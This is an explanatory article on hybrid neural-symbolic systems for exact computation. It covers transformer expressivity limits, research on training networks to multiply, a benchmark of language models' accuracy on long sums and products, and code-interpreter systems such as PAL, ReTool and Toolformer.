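# Hybrid neural-symbolic systems for exact computation: design options and trade-offs

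## What is a hybrid neural-symbolic system?

A hybrid neural-symbolic system divides a task between a neural network, which learns patterns from examples, and conventional software, which applies fixed rules to symbols such as digits, formulas or program code. In most current systems the network is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model interprets the question as the user typed it, including any ambiguities, and the software carries out the steps that have to be right. Most of the difficulty is in connecting the two, which researchers have done in several quite different ways.

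### Exact computation

In exact computation, rules determine one correct result, and a single wrong symbol makes the answer wrong. For example, the product of 74,829 and 6,153 is 460,422,837. If a machine returns 460,422,737, eight of the nine digits are right and the error is about two parts in ten million, far smaller than the error in most physical measurements, but the number would be useless as part of an encryption key.

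Many tasks don't require one exact answer. Two translations of a letter can differ in every sentence and both be good. In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) contrasts judging whether two words are near-synonyms, which is a matter of degree that no finite rule settles, with checking a hash (a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file), which follows entirely from rules and is wrong if it departs from them even slightly. Yang thinks neural networks naturally suit the graded kind of knowledge and symbolic systems the rule-bound kind, and considers finding the boundary between them an open problem in the field. Ordinary requests tend to involve both. For example, handling a customer's complaint about a bill requires a loose, sympathetic reading of the complaint and then an exact sum.

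Exact tasks are also often long. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) uses the same product as an example and lays it out as a long multiplication of 56 small steps. A procedure that got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole product right only about 57% of the time. Current language models do far better than that and answer most long-arithmetic questions correctly. But, as Mohsenvand points out, researchers measure this accuracy on samples, and a high score on a sample doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the next input. The remaining errors are also hard to spot, because a wrong nine-digit number looks just like a right one.

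### The neural part

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. According to Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, the model computes P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token wₙ given all the tokens before it. Surrounding software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs.

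Nearly all of these models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each vector with information from the vectors at earlier positions. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A single pass is one run through the layers that produces one token without writing out intermediate steps. It uses the same number of layers for "2 × 3 =" as for "74,829 × 6,153 =".

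That matters if the model has to answer at once, because it must then produce the leading digits of the product before writing any partial products. Chain of thought relaxes this requirement by having the model write intermediate steps as text before its answer, so that later passes can read them back. For the running example, it might write 74,829 × 3 = 224,487, 74,829 × 50 = 3,741,450, 74,829 × 100 = 7,482,900, and 74,829 × 6,000 = 448,974,000, and then add the four results. Nothing checks these steps, though. Every digit is still a token drawn from a probability distribution, and an error in one line usually carries into the total.

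### The symbolic part

A symbolic engine is conventional software that applies fixed rules to symbols. The engines that matter most here are interpreters, solvers and proof assistants, which differ in their inputs and outputs.

An interpreter runs a program. It returns 460422837 every time it runs the one-line Python program `print(74829 * 6153)`, because Python's whole numbers can be of any length and its multiplication follows an ordinary algorithm. A malformed program produces an error message. The interpreter does not check whether the program was the right one for the question.

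A solver takes conditions instead of instructions and determines whether they can all hold at once. Given the condition that x is a whole number with 6,153 × x = 460,422,837, it returns 74,829. If we add the condition that x is even, it reports that no such number exists, which is more informative than a search that failed to find one. The best-known solvers, SAT solvers, work on formulas whose variables are either true or false. Szeider (2026) says in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a tutorial on joining solvers to language models, that modern SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. On some problems, though, they run out of time without finding a solution or showing that none exists.

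A proof assistant such as Lean takes a precise statement and a proof written in a special language, and either accepts the proof or reports an error at a step that does not follow. A small part of the program, the kernel, does the final checking, so a reader who trusts the kernel need not trust the person or program that wrote the proof. This is unnecessary for a single multiplication but useful for statements about infinitely many cases. For example, an interpreter could confirm that a × b = b × a for a billion pairs of numbers, but a short proof establishes it for all of them.

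All of these engines need formal input. Szeider describes solvers as "precise and trustworthy, but rigid and demanding to use", and the same is true, in varying degrees, of interpreters and proof assistants. Suppose someone asks how many screws there are in a depot that holds 6,153 crates with 74,829 screws in each. Before an engine can answer, the question has to be turned into a program, a set of constraints or a theorem statement, a step known as formalization. Language models are good at this, which explains much of the current interest in hybrids, but they sometimes make mistakes. If the model writes `74829 + 6153`, the interpreter returns 80982, which is the correct sum, but the question calls for a product. A formalization is faithful when it matches what the original text meant.

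### Where the idea came from

For decades, neural and symbolic AI were rival schools. Early researchers such as John McCarthy hoped to build programs that reasoned about everyday life in formal logic. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) recounts this history and its problems: in almost any application nobody can write down all the relevant knowledge, few everyday assertions are true without exception, and logic handles raw images and sound poorly. The most persistent attempt was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write common sense down as rules. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, it now holds more than 25 million axioms. Neural networks, which learn from data and store what they learn as numbers, overtook symbolic systems in the early 2010s.

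People have been trying to combine neural networks with symbolic methods since at least the late 1980s. KBANN, a system from 1994, built logical rules into a neural network and later extracted rules from it. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a Go grandmaster in 2016, ran a conventional tree search that used neural networks to pick out promising moves. DeepProbLog, from 2018, used neural networks to supply the probabilities of basic facts in a probabilistic logic program.

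Henry Kautz, a computer scientist, sorted such systems into six types, which have become the standard reference. In plain words, they are:

- a network that takes in symbols and puts out symbols, as a language model does on its own;
- a symbolic program that calls a network, as AlphaGo does;
- a network that works alongside a symbolic program or hands its output to one;
- a network whose training draws on symbolic rules;
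- a network with rules encoded in its weights or its training objective;
- a network that reasons symbolically inside itself.

The third item is deliberately vague because sources describe that type differently. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the two parts as running in parallel, while Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, describe a cascade in which the symbolic stage takes the network's output as its input. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* also notes that no taxonomy is universally accepted.

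### What counts as neurosymbolic

Mättas and colleagues, whose survey runs to mid-2026, define neurosymbolic methods fairly strictly. A method qualifies only if it has symbolic structures with well-defined meanings that take a direct part in learning or in producing the answer. Plain tool use, such as calling a search engine and reading the results, does not qualify, and they class it as "adjacent context". A tool call qualifies if the model emits what they call a typed artifact, meaning an explicit machine-readable object such as a query, program, plan or proof, and an engine executes or checks it. Chain of thought qualifies only if its steps have a formal structure that an engine can check.

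Others define the term much more broadly. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, argues that a system that calls code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the work, so Code Interpreter, ChatGPT's tool for running programs, counts. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte classify language models with tools as neuro-symbolic. Kautz seems to lean this way too, since the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes his project as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools. Belle and Marcus also count code interpreters, but concede in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in quite the same way as a SAT solver.

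The broad definition may include too much to be useful. Marcus also counts the coding agent Claude Code as neurosymbolic, partly because it has a large block of if-then rules at its centre, and by that standard a chatbot with a keyword filter might qualify. The choice of definition matters less for exact computation. A model that writes a Python program for the screws question meets even the strict definition, because the program is a typed artifact and the interpreter executes it. It is unclear whether a call such as a calculator request with two bare numbers qualifies, but the multiplication is exact either way.

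A deeper objection is that hybrid systems are misguided altogether. Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, "The bitter lesson", that methods relying on search, learning and ever more computing power keep beating methods that rely on human insight about a subject. He told *Nature*, in the article that *Scientific American* reprinted, that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His argument is strong against projects like Cyc but weaker against an interpreter or a solver, which holds no hand-written knowledge of a subject and simply executes what a learned model gives it. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, observe that solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers are already central to current frontier models, both in use and as a source of training signals.

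The boundary is also blurry on the neural side, because a network may contain something like symbols without a symbolic engine attached. Smolensky (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that symbolic structures can closely approximate the internal vectors of language models working on arithmetic, logic, code and language. Close approximation is weaker than exactness, though, so this finding doesn't establish that a model will get the last digit of an answer right.

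### The designs and how they differ

Five designs cover most of the work on exact computation. In code execution, the model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, as in the Program-Aided Language model (PAL). In solver pipelines such as Logic-LM, the model translates a question into logical formulas and a solver works out the answer. In proof checking, a model proposes formal proofs and a proof assistant accepts or rejects them, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which uses Lean. Built-in computation places an exact arithmetic circuit inside the network, so the calculation happens during a single pass. In certified stepwise computation, as in Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, a network performs a written procedure one small step at a time. The number of possible steps is finite, so checking them all covers inputs of any length.

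At least when exactness is the goal, four questions distinguish hybrid systems better than Kautz's types do: where the exact step runs, who or what decides to use it, what passes between the neural and symbolic parts, and what is guaranteed.

With an interpreter, a solver or a proof assistant, the exact step runs outside the network, in software that programmers have tested for years. With built-in circuits, it runs inside the network. Sketchpad falls between the two, because the network produces every digit of the result while a conventional program lays out the sheet, shows the network three cells at a time and records its outputs. Mohsenvand objects that ordinary tool use takes the computation out of the network. That matters a great deal to someone studying what networks can reliably do, but not to someone who only needs the product.

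Either a programmer or the model can decide when to use the exact part. In a fixed workflow, a programmer has decided in advance to send every question to the solver. In tool calling, the model's output determines whether a tool runs. The UNC Charlotte slides describe how this works. The model receives a description of each tool, including its name, parameters and what it returns. When the model outputs a correctly formatted request, the runtime (the conventional code around the model) runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Szeider regards this as the decisive jump, since the model now determines whether and when to use an external tool. The model can therefore also fail to call the calculator, in which case the calculator's exactness doesn't help.

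The neural part may pass the symbolic part two numbers, a program, a set of constraints, a theorem with its proof, or, if the symbolic part is a built-in circuit, vectors. A richer format lets the model pose harder problems but also gives it more ways to pose them incorrectly. After a tool call, a result such as 460422837 comes back as text, and the model still has to copy the nine digits into its reply, which is another neural step.

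Guarantees vary most of all, and each covers less than it might seem to. An interpreter guarantees the result of the program it received. A solver guarantees that its answer meets the stated constraints, or that no answer does. A kernel guarantees that the theorem follows from the assumptions. A certificate, meaning a finite, repeatable check, can establish that a network computes correctly on a whole class of inputs. Each guarantee also depends on a trusted base, the parts that must be correct but that the guarantee doesn't check, such as the interpreter, the kernel, the hardware or Sketchpad's surrounding program. Marra and colleagues add that any guarantee covers the user's actual requirement only if the specification, the formal statement of what the answer must satisfy, captures that requirement faithfully. In the depot example, the interpreter guarantees the product of 74,829 and 6,153,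 but not that the model was right to read the question as calling for a product.

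## What can transformers compute exactly, and where do they still err?

People who attach an interpreter to a language model presumably do so because the model alone isn't good enough at exact computation. There are three possible reasons. Perhaps no setting of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would produce the right answer in a single pass. Perhaps a good setting exists but training doesn't find it. Or perhaps the model works through a sound procedure in writing and makes a mistake in one of the steps. Discussions of arithmetic often conflate these problems, though they call for different remedies. More layers won't help much if the training method is at fault, and a model that makes one mistake in several thousand steps may need only a checker.

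### What a single pass can express

Computer scientists study which functions transformers can express by comparing them with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Each gate computes something simple from the bits it receives, and the final gates output the answer. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another.

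TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input length n grows and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially in n (like n² or n⁵, not 2ⁿ). The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. All except NOT can read any number of bits at once. Removing the MAJORITY gates gives a weaker class called AC⁰. The difference is essentially the ability to count, since AC⁰ circuits cannot determine whether most of the bits in a long input are 1.

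A transformer resembles a TC⁰ circuit, since it has a fixed number of layers and processes all positions in parallel. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a single pass can't compute anything outside TC⁰ if the numbers inside the network have "log precision", meaning that the bits per number grow only with the logarithm of the input length. That is about enough bits to store the address of any position in the input. The usual proof, described in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and connects these circuits. Attention is the operation that needs counting gates, because it averages up to n numbers for an input of length n. The combined circuit has constant depth because the number of layers doesn't depend on the input.

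Merrill and Sabharwal identify specific tasks that a single transformer pass will get wrong on some sufficiently long inputs, provided that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Almost everyone expects that it is, but nobody has proved it. One of these tasks is Horn satisfiability, which means deciding whether a set of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" can all hold together. The natural method is to apply a rule, use its conclusion to trigger another rule, and so on. This chain may be as long as the list of rules, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually runs out of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the theorem doesn't rule out success on short inputs and doesn't cover a model that reads back its own output.

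Long multiplication is in TC⁰, even though each carry in the schoolbook procedure depends on the one before. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) lists the product of two numbers among the functions in the class, and even the product of n numbers. Carries don't have to be computed in sequence. When two numbers are added, a carry arrives at a given column exactly when some column to the right generates one and every column in between passes it on. A circuit can check every possible starting column at the same time. To multiply, the circuit first computes all the products of single digits at once and then adds up the results, which is the step that requires counting.

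This counting is unavoidable. According to *Iterated multiplication in VTC⁰* (2020), addition is in AC⁰, while multiplication is complete for TC⁰, which means it is as hard as any problem in that class. Real chips use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, rather than log precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with fixed precision, a single pass can compute only what is in AC⁰, so no fixed network can multiply numbers of unlimited length in one pass. This limit has little to do with practice, because 16 bits are enough to distinguish 65,536 positions and nobody asks for products of that size in one pass.

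The argument has a second gap, because an upper bound shows that transformers can do at most what TC⁰ circuits can, not that they can do all of it. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a result that closes most of this gap. Log-precision transformers can compute everything in TC⁰, provided that their internal vectors may get polynomially wider as inputs get longer. For numbers of any given length, then, some transformer multiplies them exactly in a single pass. The errors real models make on four-digit products must therefore have another explanation.

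### What written working adds

Chain of thought lifts the limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta, crediting a later paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, report that a log-precision transformer that may write polynomially many tokens before answering can solve all the yes-or-no problems in PTIME and no others. Exact arithmetic fits this format, since one can ask about each bit of a product separately. The proof uses an idealised attention that splits its weight evenly among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest, whereas attention in real models gives every position some weight.

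One half of the result is easy. Each pass takes polynomial time, there are polynomially many of them, and so an ordinary computer can run the whole thing. The other half requires showing that a transformer can imitate any polynomial-time computation, and the proof does so with a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes down each step of the machine as text: what the head wrote, which way it moved, what state the machine is in now. The awkward part is that a transformer has no tape. To take the next step it has to recover the symbol currently under the head, which it does in three moves:

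1. It adds up all the recorded movements, which gives the head's current position.
2. It finds the most recent earlier step at which the head stood in that position.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote there at that step.

A log-precision transformer that writes only logarithmically many intermediate tokens still can't compute anything outside TC⁰, so in this theory a sentence or two of reasoning adds no computational power. To go beyond TC⁰, the number of intermediate tokens must grow faster than logarithmically with input length. In this construction, the transformer writes text for every step of the machine it simulates, which is an inefficient way to run a program.

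A theorem of this kind proves that suitable weights exist, but it gives no reason to think that training will produce them or that a trained model will write out ten thousand steps without a mistake.

### What training finds

To see what a network has to learn in order to multiply, it helps to write the procedure out by digit. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that for 74,829 × 6,153 we have a₀ = 9, a₁ = 2, a₂ = 8, a₃ = 4, a₄ = 7 and b₀ = 3, b₁ = 5, b₂ = 1, b₃ = 6. The formula for digit cₖ of the product, as Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give it, goes as follows:

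- sₖ is the sum of all the products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k.
- ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column (zero for the first).
- cₖ is the last digit of ĉₖ, and the new carry rₖ is whatever remains when we drop that digit.

For k = 3, four pairs of digits have positions that add up to 3. Their products are 9 × 6 = 54, 2 × 1 = 2, 8 × 5 = 40 and 4 × 3 = 12, which add up to 108. Adding the carry of 4 from column 2 gives 112, so we write 2 and carry 11. The 2 matches the fourth digit from the right in 460,422,837.

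The four products behind that one digit use all the digits from a₀ to a₃ and from b₀ to b₃, and the carry of 4 depends on the columns to the right. The leading digits are harder to get right, and a model answering at once has to write them first. In column 6 the products add up to 31 and the incoming carry is 9, for a total of 40. If the carry had been 8, the total would have been 39 and the answer would have started with 459 instead of 460.

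Bai and colleagues wrote all numbers backwards, units first, so that their network would produce the leading digits last. They trained a small transformer from scratch, with two layers and four attention heads (attention mechanisms that work side by side in a layer), on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. With standard training, it got fewer than 1% of new products right. It got about 81% of the individual digits right, but a product with any wrong digit is of little use in exact computation. A network with twelve layers and eight heads did no better.

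The network learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one almost immediately, then the third from the right. It never learned the four in between, which depend on the most pairs of digits. Bai and colleagues think training settled in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights improves the result even though much better configurations exist.

The same small architecture can learn better solutions, because it reached 100% accuracy on 1,000 unseen products when the researchers trained it differently. The method, implicit chain of thought, starts with training examples that include written working. For 12 × 34, the working would be the partial products 48 and 360 and the running total 408. After each pass through the training data, the researchers delete a few more tokens from the beginning of the working until only the question and answer remain, so the finished network answers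 without writing any steps.

They found that heads in this network's first layer each pick out a pair of digits and store information about their product at some position in the sequence, and heads in the second layer collect the products needed for the current digit. They also tested whether a simple linear formula could read the running total ĉₖ from the network's internal vectors. It recovered the total far more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one.

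Because the failed network never builds up the running total ĉₖ, Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network to do so directly. They attached a small extra output to the second layer and penalised the network whenever that output missed ĉₖ. With this auxiliary loss, the network got 99% of products right without seeing written working at any stage. They acknowledge that the method is specific to multiplication. Someone who already knew the algorithm had to specify which intermediate quantity the network should compute, and for most problems that people would like a model to learn, nobody knows which quantities to specify.

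Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, thinks that this line of work misdiagnoses the problem. In Wei's view, each answer digit depends on far-apart digits because of the set-up, not because of multiplication itself. A child doing long multiplication looks at only a couple of digits and a carry at a time.

Wei's demonstration multiplies binary numbers on a grid, where the cell in row i and column j starts out holding aᵢbⱼ. At each step, every value moves one cell down and one to the left, so all products with the same i + j eventually land in the same cell of the leftmost column, where carries pass to the next cell down. Each step involves only a cell and its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule in 15 seconds from numbers of two to six bits. Applied repeatedly, it then correctly multiplied every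 pair Wei sampled, with numbers of up to 4,096 bits (about 1,233 decimal digits).

The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that a transformer would succeed with a better layout. When Wei gave a small transformer the same grid, it learned the single step perfectly, but its accuracy on longer numbers fell to zero when it had to repeat the step. The successful network also had two advantages that Bai's didn't. Its grid starts with every product of two digits already filled in, and it can run for as many steps as it needs (4,106 for the longest numbers), whereas a transformer's single pass has a fixed number of layers. Wei accepts that the long-range dependency is real for a transformer reading digits in a row. The two papers therefore seem compatible on the facts, and Wei refutes the looser claim that multiplication is inherently hard for neural networks.

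In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to multiply two five-digit numbers and tested them on 10,000 unseen problems. A single layer scored 0%, and reversing the digits of the answer didn't help by itself. Adding layers alone raised the score to 79.1%, and doing both raised it to 99.9%, with no written working and no auxiliary loss. Yet Bai and colleagues also reversed their digits and tried a deeper network, and they got under 1% on an easier problem.

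It isn't clear why the results differ. Qiu and colleagues trained on 5,000 batches of 64 randomly generated problems, or 320,000 examples if every batch was new, while Bai and colleagues reused a fixed set of 80,800. The learning rates also differed, and Bai's team reversed the digits of the factors as well as the answer. Neither group tested which of these differences matters. The safest reading is that standard training can get stuck on multiplication but doesn't always.

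### How reliable long written working is

Most users work with large models that can write out their working at length, rather than two-layer networks trained only on products. These large models have improved greatly. When Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, to multiply pairs of five-digit numbers and give only the answer, it got 5 out of 100 right.

On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand tested ten newer models on 220 addition and multiplication problems, with twenty at each length. The sums used numbers with 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 digits, and the products used numbers with 2, 4, 6, 10, 15 and 20 digits. He had fixed the problems and the scoring rule in advance, which is reassuring because he was also testing his own Sketchpad. Sketchpad solved all 220. The prompt asked for the exact integer, and each model got one attempt per problem. Nearly all had a budget of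 32,768 output tokens, including reasoning, and a reply that ran out of tokens counted as wrong.

| Model | Sums, 10–100 digits (of 60) | Sums, 300 digits (of 20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products, 2–20 digits (of 120) | All (of 220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |
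| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 54 | 7 | 0 | 107 | 168 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 93 | 156 |
| GLM-5.3 | 50 | 4 | 0 | 98 | 152 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 | 121 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no written working | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |

(The smallest model did even worse with chain of thought. It solved 3 problems and used up its budget on the other 217.)

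The top four models made no mistakes on the products, including those of two 20-digit numbers, each of which involves 400 single-digit products. They failed on the sums, which are much simpler but much longer. A sum of two 1,000-digit numbers has a thousand columns, and the model has to copy, align and add every one.

Many of the weaker models' failures, and nine of Gemini 4 Argon's thirteen, were replies that ran out of tokens. The surrounding software can detect this and try something else. In all their errors, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within the budget and returned a wrong number. These errors cause much more trouble because the software has no easy way to catch them. The wrong sums differed from the correct ones in 1 to 637 digits. A difference of hundreds of digits would fit a dropped or repeated digit that shifted everything after it, although Mohsenvand doesn't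 diagnose individual errors.

We can estimate a rough error rate per step from these scores. GPT-6.1 Sol's forty longest sums, twenty of 300 digits and twenty of 1,000, contain 26,000 columns, and it got three of the sums wrong. If each wrong sum came from one slip, that is about one slip in 8,700 columns. At that rate, and if slips are independent, a 20-digit sum would go wrong about once in 430 attempts and a 1,000-digit sum about once in nine. To get 1,000-digit sums right 99.9% of the time, the model could slip only about once in a million columns. This estimate is crude because it rests on three errors, and two of them fell on the 300-digit sums, whereas with a constant rate per column we would expect more errors on the 1,000-digit ones. Still, it gives an idea of how reliable each step must be for long calculations to be dependable.

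The perfect scores also need careful interpretation, because a model that fails 14% of the time would still get 20 out of 20 in about one of every twenty such tests. Pooling all 120 products brings the plausible failure rate below about 2.5%. That is excellent for homework, but a payroll system that multiplies a million pairs of numbers a month could still make anywhere from no errors to 25,000 each month. The one-problem gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 isn't meaningful, as Mohsenvand points out.

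### Does the architecture force pattern storage?

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, observes that language models can explain an algorithm flawlessly and then fail to carry it out, and argues that the transformer's design makes this failure unavoidable. In Zhang's view, a model that appears to calculate is retrieving and blending stored patterns, and scaling it up will not change that.

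Zhang argues from the structure of a transformer layer that training can only make the model memorise multiplication questions and answers. Attention produces weighted averages of existing vectors. When the model reads "43 × 78 =", attention can represent the request but can't create the vector for 3354, which has to come from the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that transforms every position separately. The feed-forward networks that Zhang considers are piecewise linear, so their graphs consist of flat pieces joined at creases. The surface x × y is curved everywhere, so no such network can equal it over all real numbers. As confirmation, Zhang adds that multiplication needs serial carries and lies outside TC⁰.

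The confirmation is wrong, since multiplication is in TC⁰. The theorem about flat pieces is true, but it concerns multiplying arbitrary real numbers in one layer. A transformer only needs to multiply digits, and there are only a hundred pairs of those. Suppose that x₄ is 1 when the first digit is a 4 and 0 otherwise, and that y₇ does the same for a 7 in the second digit. Then max(0, x₄ + y₇ − 1) equals 1 for the pair (4, 7) and 0 for every other pair. Zhang's feed-forward networks contain units of this kind. A hundred of them, each weighted by the product of its pair (28 for this one), reproduce the multiplication table exactly. The remaining steps are adding, which is linear, and splitting the running total into a digit and a carry. For two four-digit numbers the running total never exceeds 350, so a finite table can handle the splitting too.

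A table of a hundred products is a set of stored patterns, but so are the times tables that schoolchildren learn. The question is whether the network combines the stored pieces according to a general rule, and the successful network of Bai and colleagues is a counterexample to Zhang's claim. It trained on about 0.1% of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and got all 1,000 of its test problems right, which it could hardly have done by looking up similar questions. Zhang could fairly object that this network had special help and had to learn only multiplication, whereas the claim concerns models trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. But the networks of Qiu and colleagues learned from next-token prediction alone and reached 99.9%. The architecture permits pattern storage, and sometimes training produces only that, as in the failed network, which got 81% of digits right,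 but pattern storage is not inevitable.

Zhang's own experiments are better evidence than the theory. He gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompts that spelled out every partial product to compute, so the models had no planning to do. On five-digit products, Claude got all twenty right, Gemini 95% and GPT-4o 5%. On ten-digit products, all three scored zero, though Claude and Gemini still got 95–100% of the individual steps right and went wrong in the final addition. By October 2026, four models, including the newer Claude and Gemini, got every 20-digit product right, and their errors now appeared in sums of 100 digits or more. A limit of the architecture should have stayed at the same length, so this looks like an error rate per step that keeps falling but hasn't reached zero.

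## What does a model gain from running code?

The simplest way to avoid slips in long written working is to have an interpreter do the calculation. GPT-6.1 Sol got three of its forty longest sums wrong in Mohsenvand's test, and each of those sums takes one line of Python. The model would only have to copy the digits into the line and the total back out. But few people type bare sums into a language model. When a question is in words, the model also has to work out what the program should compute, and much of the research on running code is about how models learn to do that.

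### One call, step by step

Suppose the depot holds 6,153 crates with 74,829 screws in each, and someone wants to know how many boxes of 250 the screws would fill and how many screws would be left over. The steps below follow *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a system from ByteDance. Other systems use different formats but work in much the same way.

1. The model receives the question along with instructions on how to format a program. It writes some ordinary text, perhaps a remark that it needs the total first, and then a marker that opens a block of code.
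2. It writes a program, one token at a time, like any other text:

   ```python
   crates = 6153
   screws_per_crate = 74829
   total = crates * screws_per_crate
   boxes, left_over = divmod(total, 250)
   print(boxes, left_over)
   ```

3. It writes a marker that closes the block. The runtime watches for this marker and pauses generation when it appears.
4. The runtime cuts the program out of the text and sends it to a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage. The interpreter runs it there and prints `1841691 87`.
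5. The runtime adds this output to the text, between two more markers. If the program had crashed, the runtime would have added the error message instead, so that the model could try to fix the program.
6. Generation resumes. The network processes the output like any other text, then either writes another program or gives the answer: 1,841,691 full boxes, with 87 screws left over.

The network itself doesn't change during any of this, but some of the tokens it reads now come from an interpreter.

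The total of 460,422,837 screws never appears in the text because the program doesn't print it. The model handles only the three numbers in the question and the two in the output, and the interpreter computes everything in between exactly. The network still has to decide when to run code, write the program and read the output, and models sometimes skip calls, make unnecessary ones or misread the results.

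### The first systems

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed this idea at almost the same time, in November 2022. Both mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, without training it further. The prompt contained a few solved examples, each with a program as its solution, and Codex wrote a similar program for the new question. Usually the interpreter ran the finished program once, and its output was the answer.

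In one multiple-choice test, Chen, Ma and colleagues fed the program's output back to the model. One program calculated when two trains would meet and returned 2.05, meaning 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., but none of the answer options was in that format. The model had to convert this to a clock time (1:03 p.m.) and pick the matching option.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with chain of thought and with programs. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and FinQA contains questions about companies' financial reports.

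| Model and test | Written working | Program and interpreter | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GSM8K | 65.6 | 72.0 | Gao and colleagues |
| Codex, GSM-Hard | 23.1 | 61.2 | Gao and colleagues |
| Codex, FinQA | 40.4 | 64.5 | Chen, Ma and colleagues |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 92.0 | 97.2 | Chen, Ma and colleagues |
| GPT-4, FinQA | 58.2 | 74.0 | Chen, Ma and colleagues |

Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random number of up to seven digits. The story and the required reasoning stayed the same, but chain of thought's score fell by nearly two thirds. The written reasoning was almost identical in both versions for 16 of the 25 questions they compared, so most of the errors came from arithmetic. The score with programs also fell, by 11 points. Arithmetic can't explain that drop, since Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as small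 ones. Either Codex wrote worse programs for the altered questions or some of those questions no longer made sense.

"PAL: Program-aided Language Models" also tested whether the gain came from running the code or just from reasoning in code. Codex wrote the same kind of program but then stated the result itself, without an interpreter. Its score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, well below ordinary chain of thought. This is probably because a program names its intermediate quantities without working out their values, so the model had to do all the arithmetic at the end.

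Chen, Ma and colleagues found that Codex gained more from writing programs than from having a calculator correct the equations in its written working. On GSM8K, the calculator raised the chain-of-thought baseline from 63.1% to 65.4%, while programs reached 71.6%. They attribute the calculator's small gain to the rigid software that had to find the equations in the text, which missed many of them. A program can also express things that a calculator can't, such as a loop with fifty rounds or an equation to solve for an unknown interest rate.

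Programs removed the arithmetic errors but not the others. Chen, Ma and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on another set of financial questions. In 47% the program used a wrong value from the document, in 33% its logic was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. The remaining 5% were correct. All the errors were errors of formalization, which an interpreter cannot detect.

In *Toolformer*, Schick et al. (2023) wanted GPT-J, a small open model, to decide when to call a tool without a prompt telling it to. They had GPT-J suggest places in a large collection of web text where a call might help, then ran each call. They kept a call only if its result improved GPT-J's prediction of the following words by a set margin, compared with having no call or a call without its result. For example, in a sentence saying that 400 out of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, the call 400 / 1400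 returns 0.29, which makes "29%" easy to predict. In a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J suggested 85 / 23, but the result didn't help it predict the text, so the call was dropped. They then trained GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls inserted.

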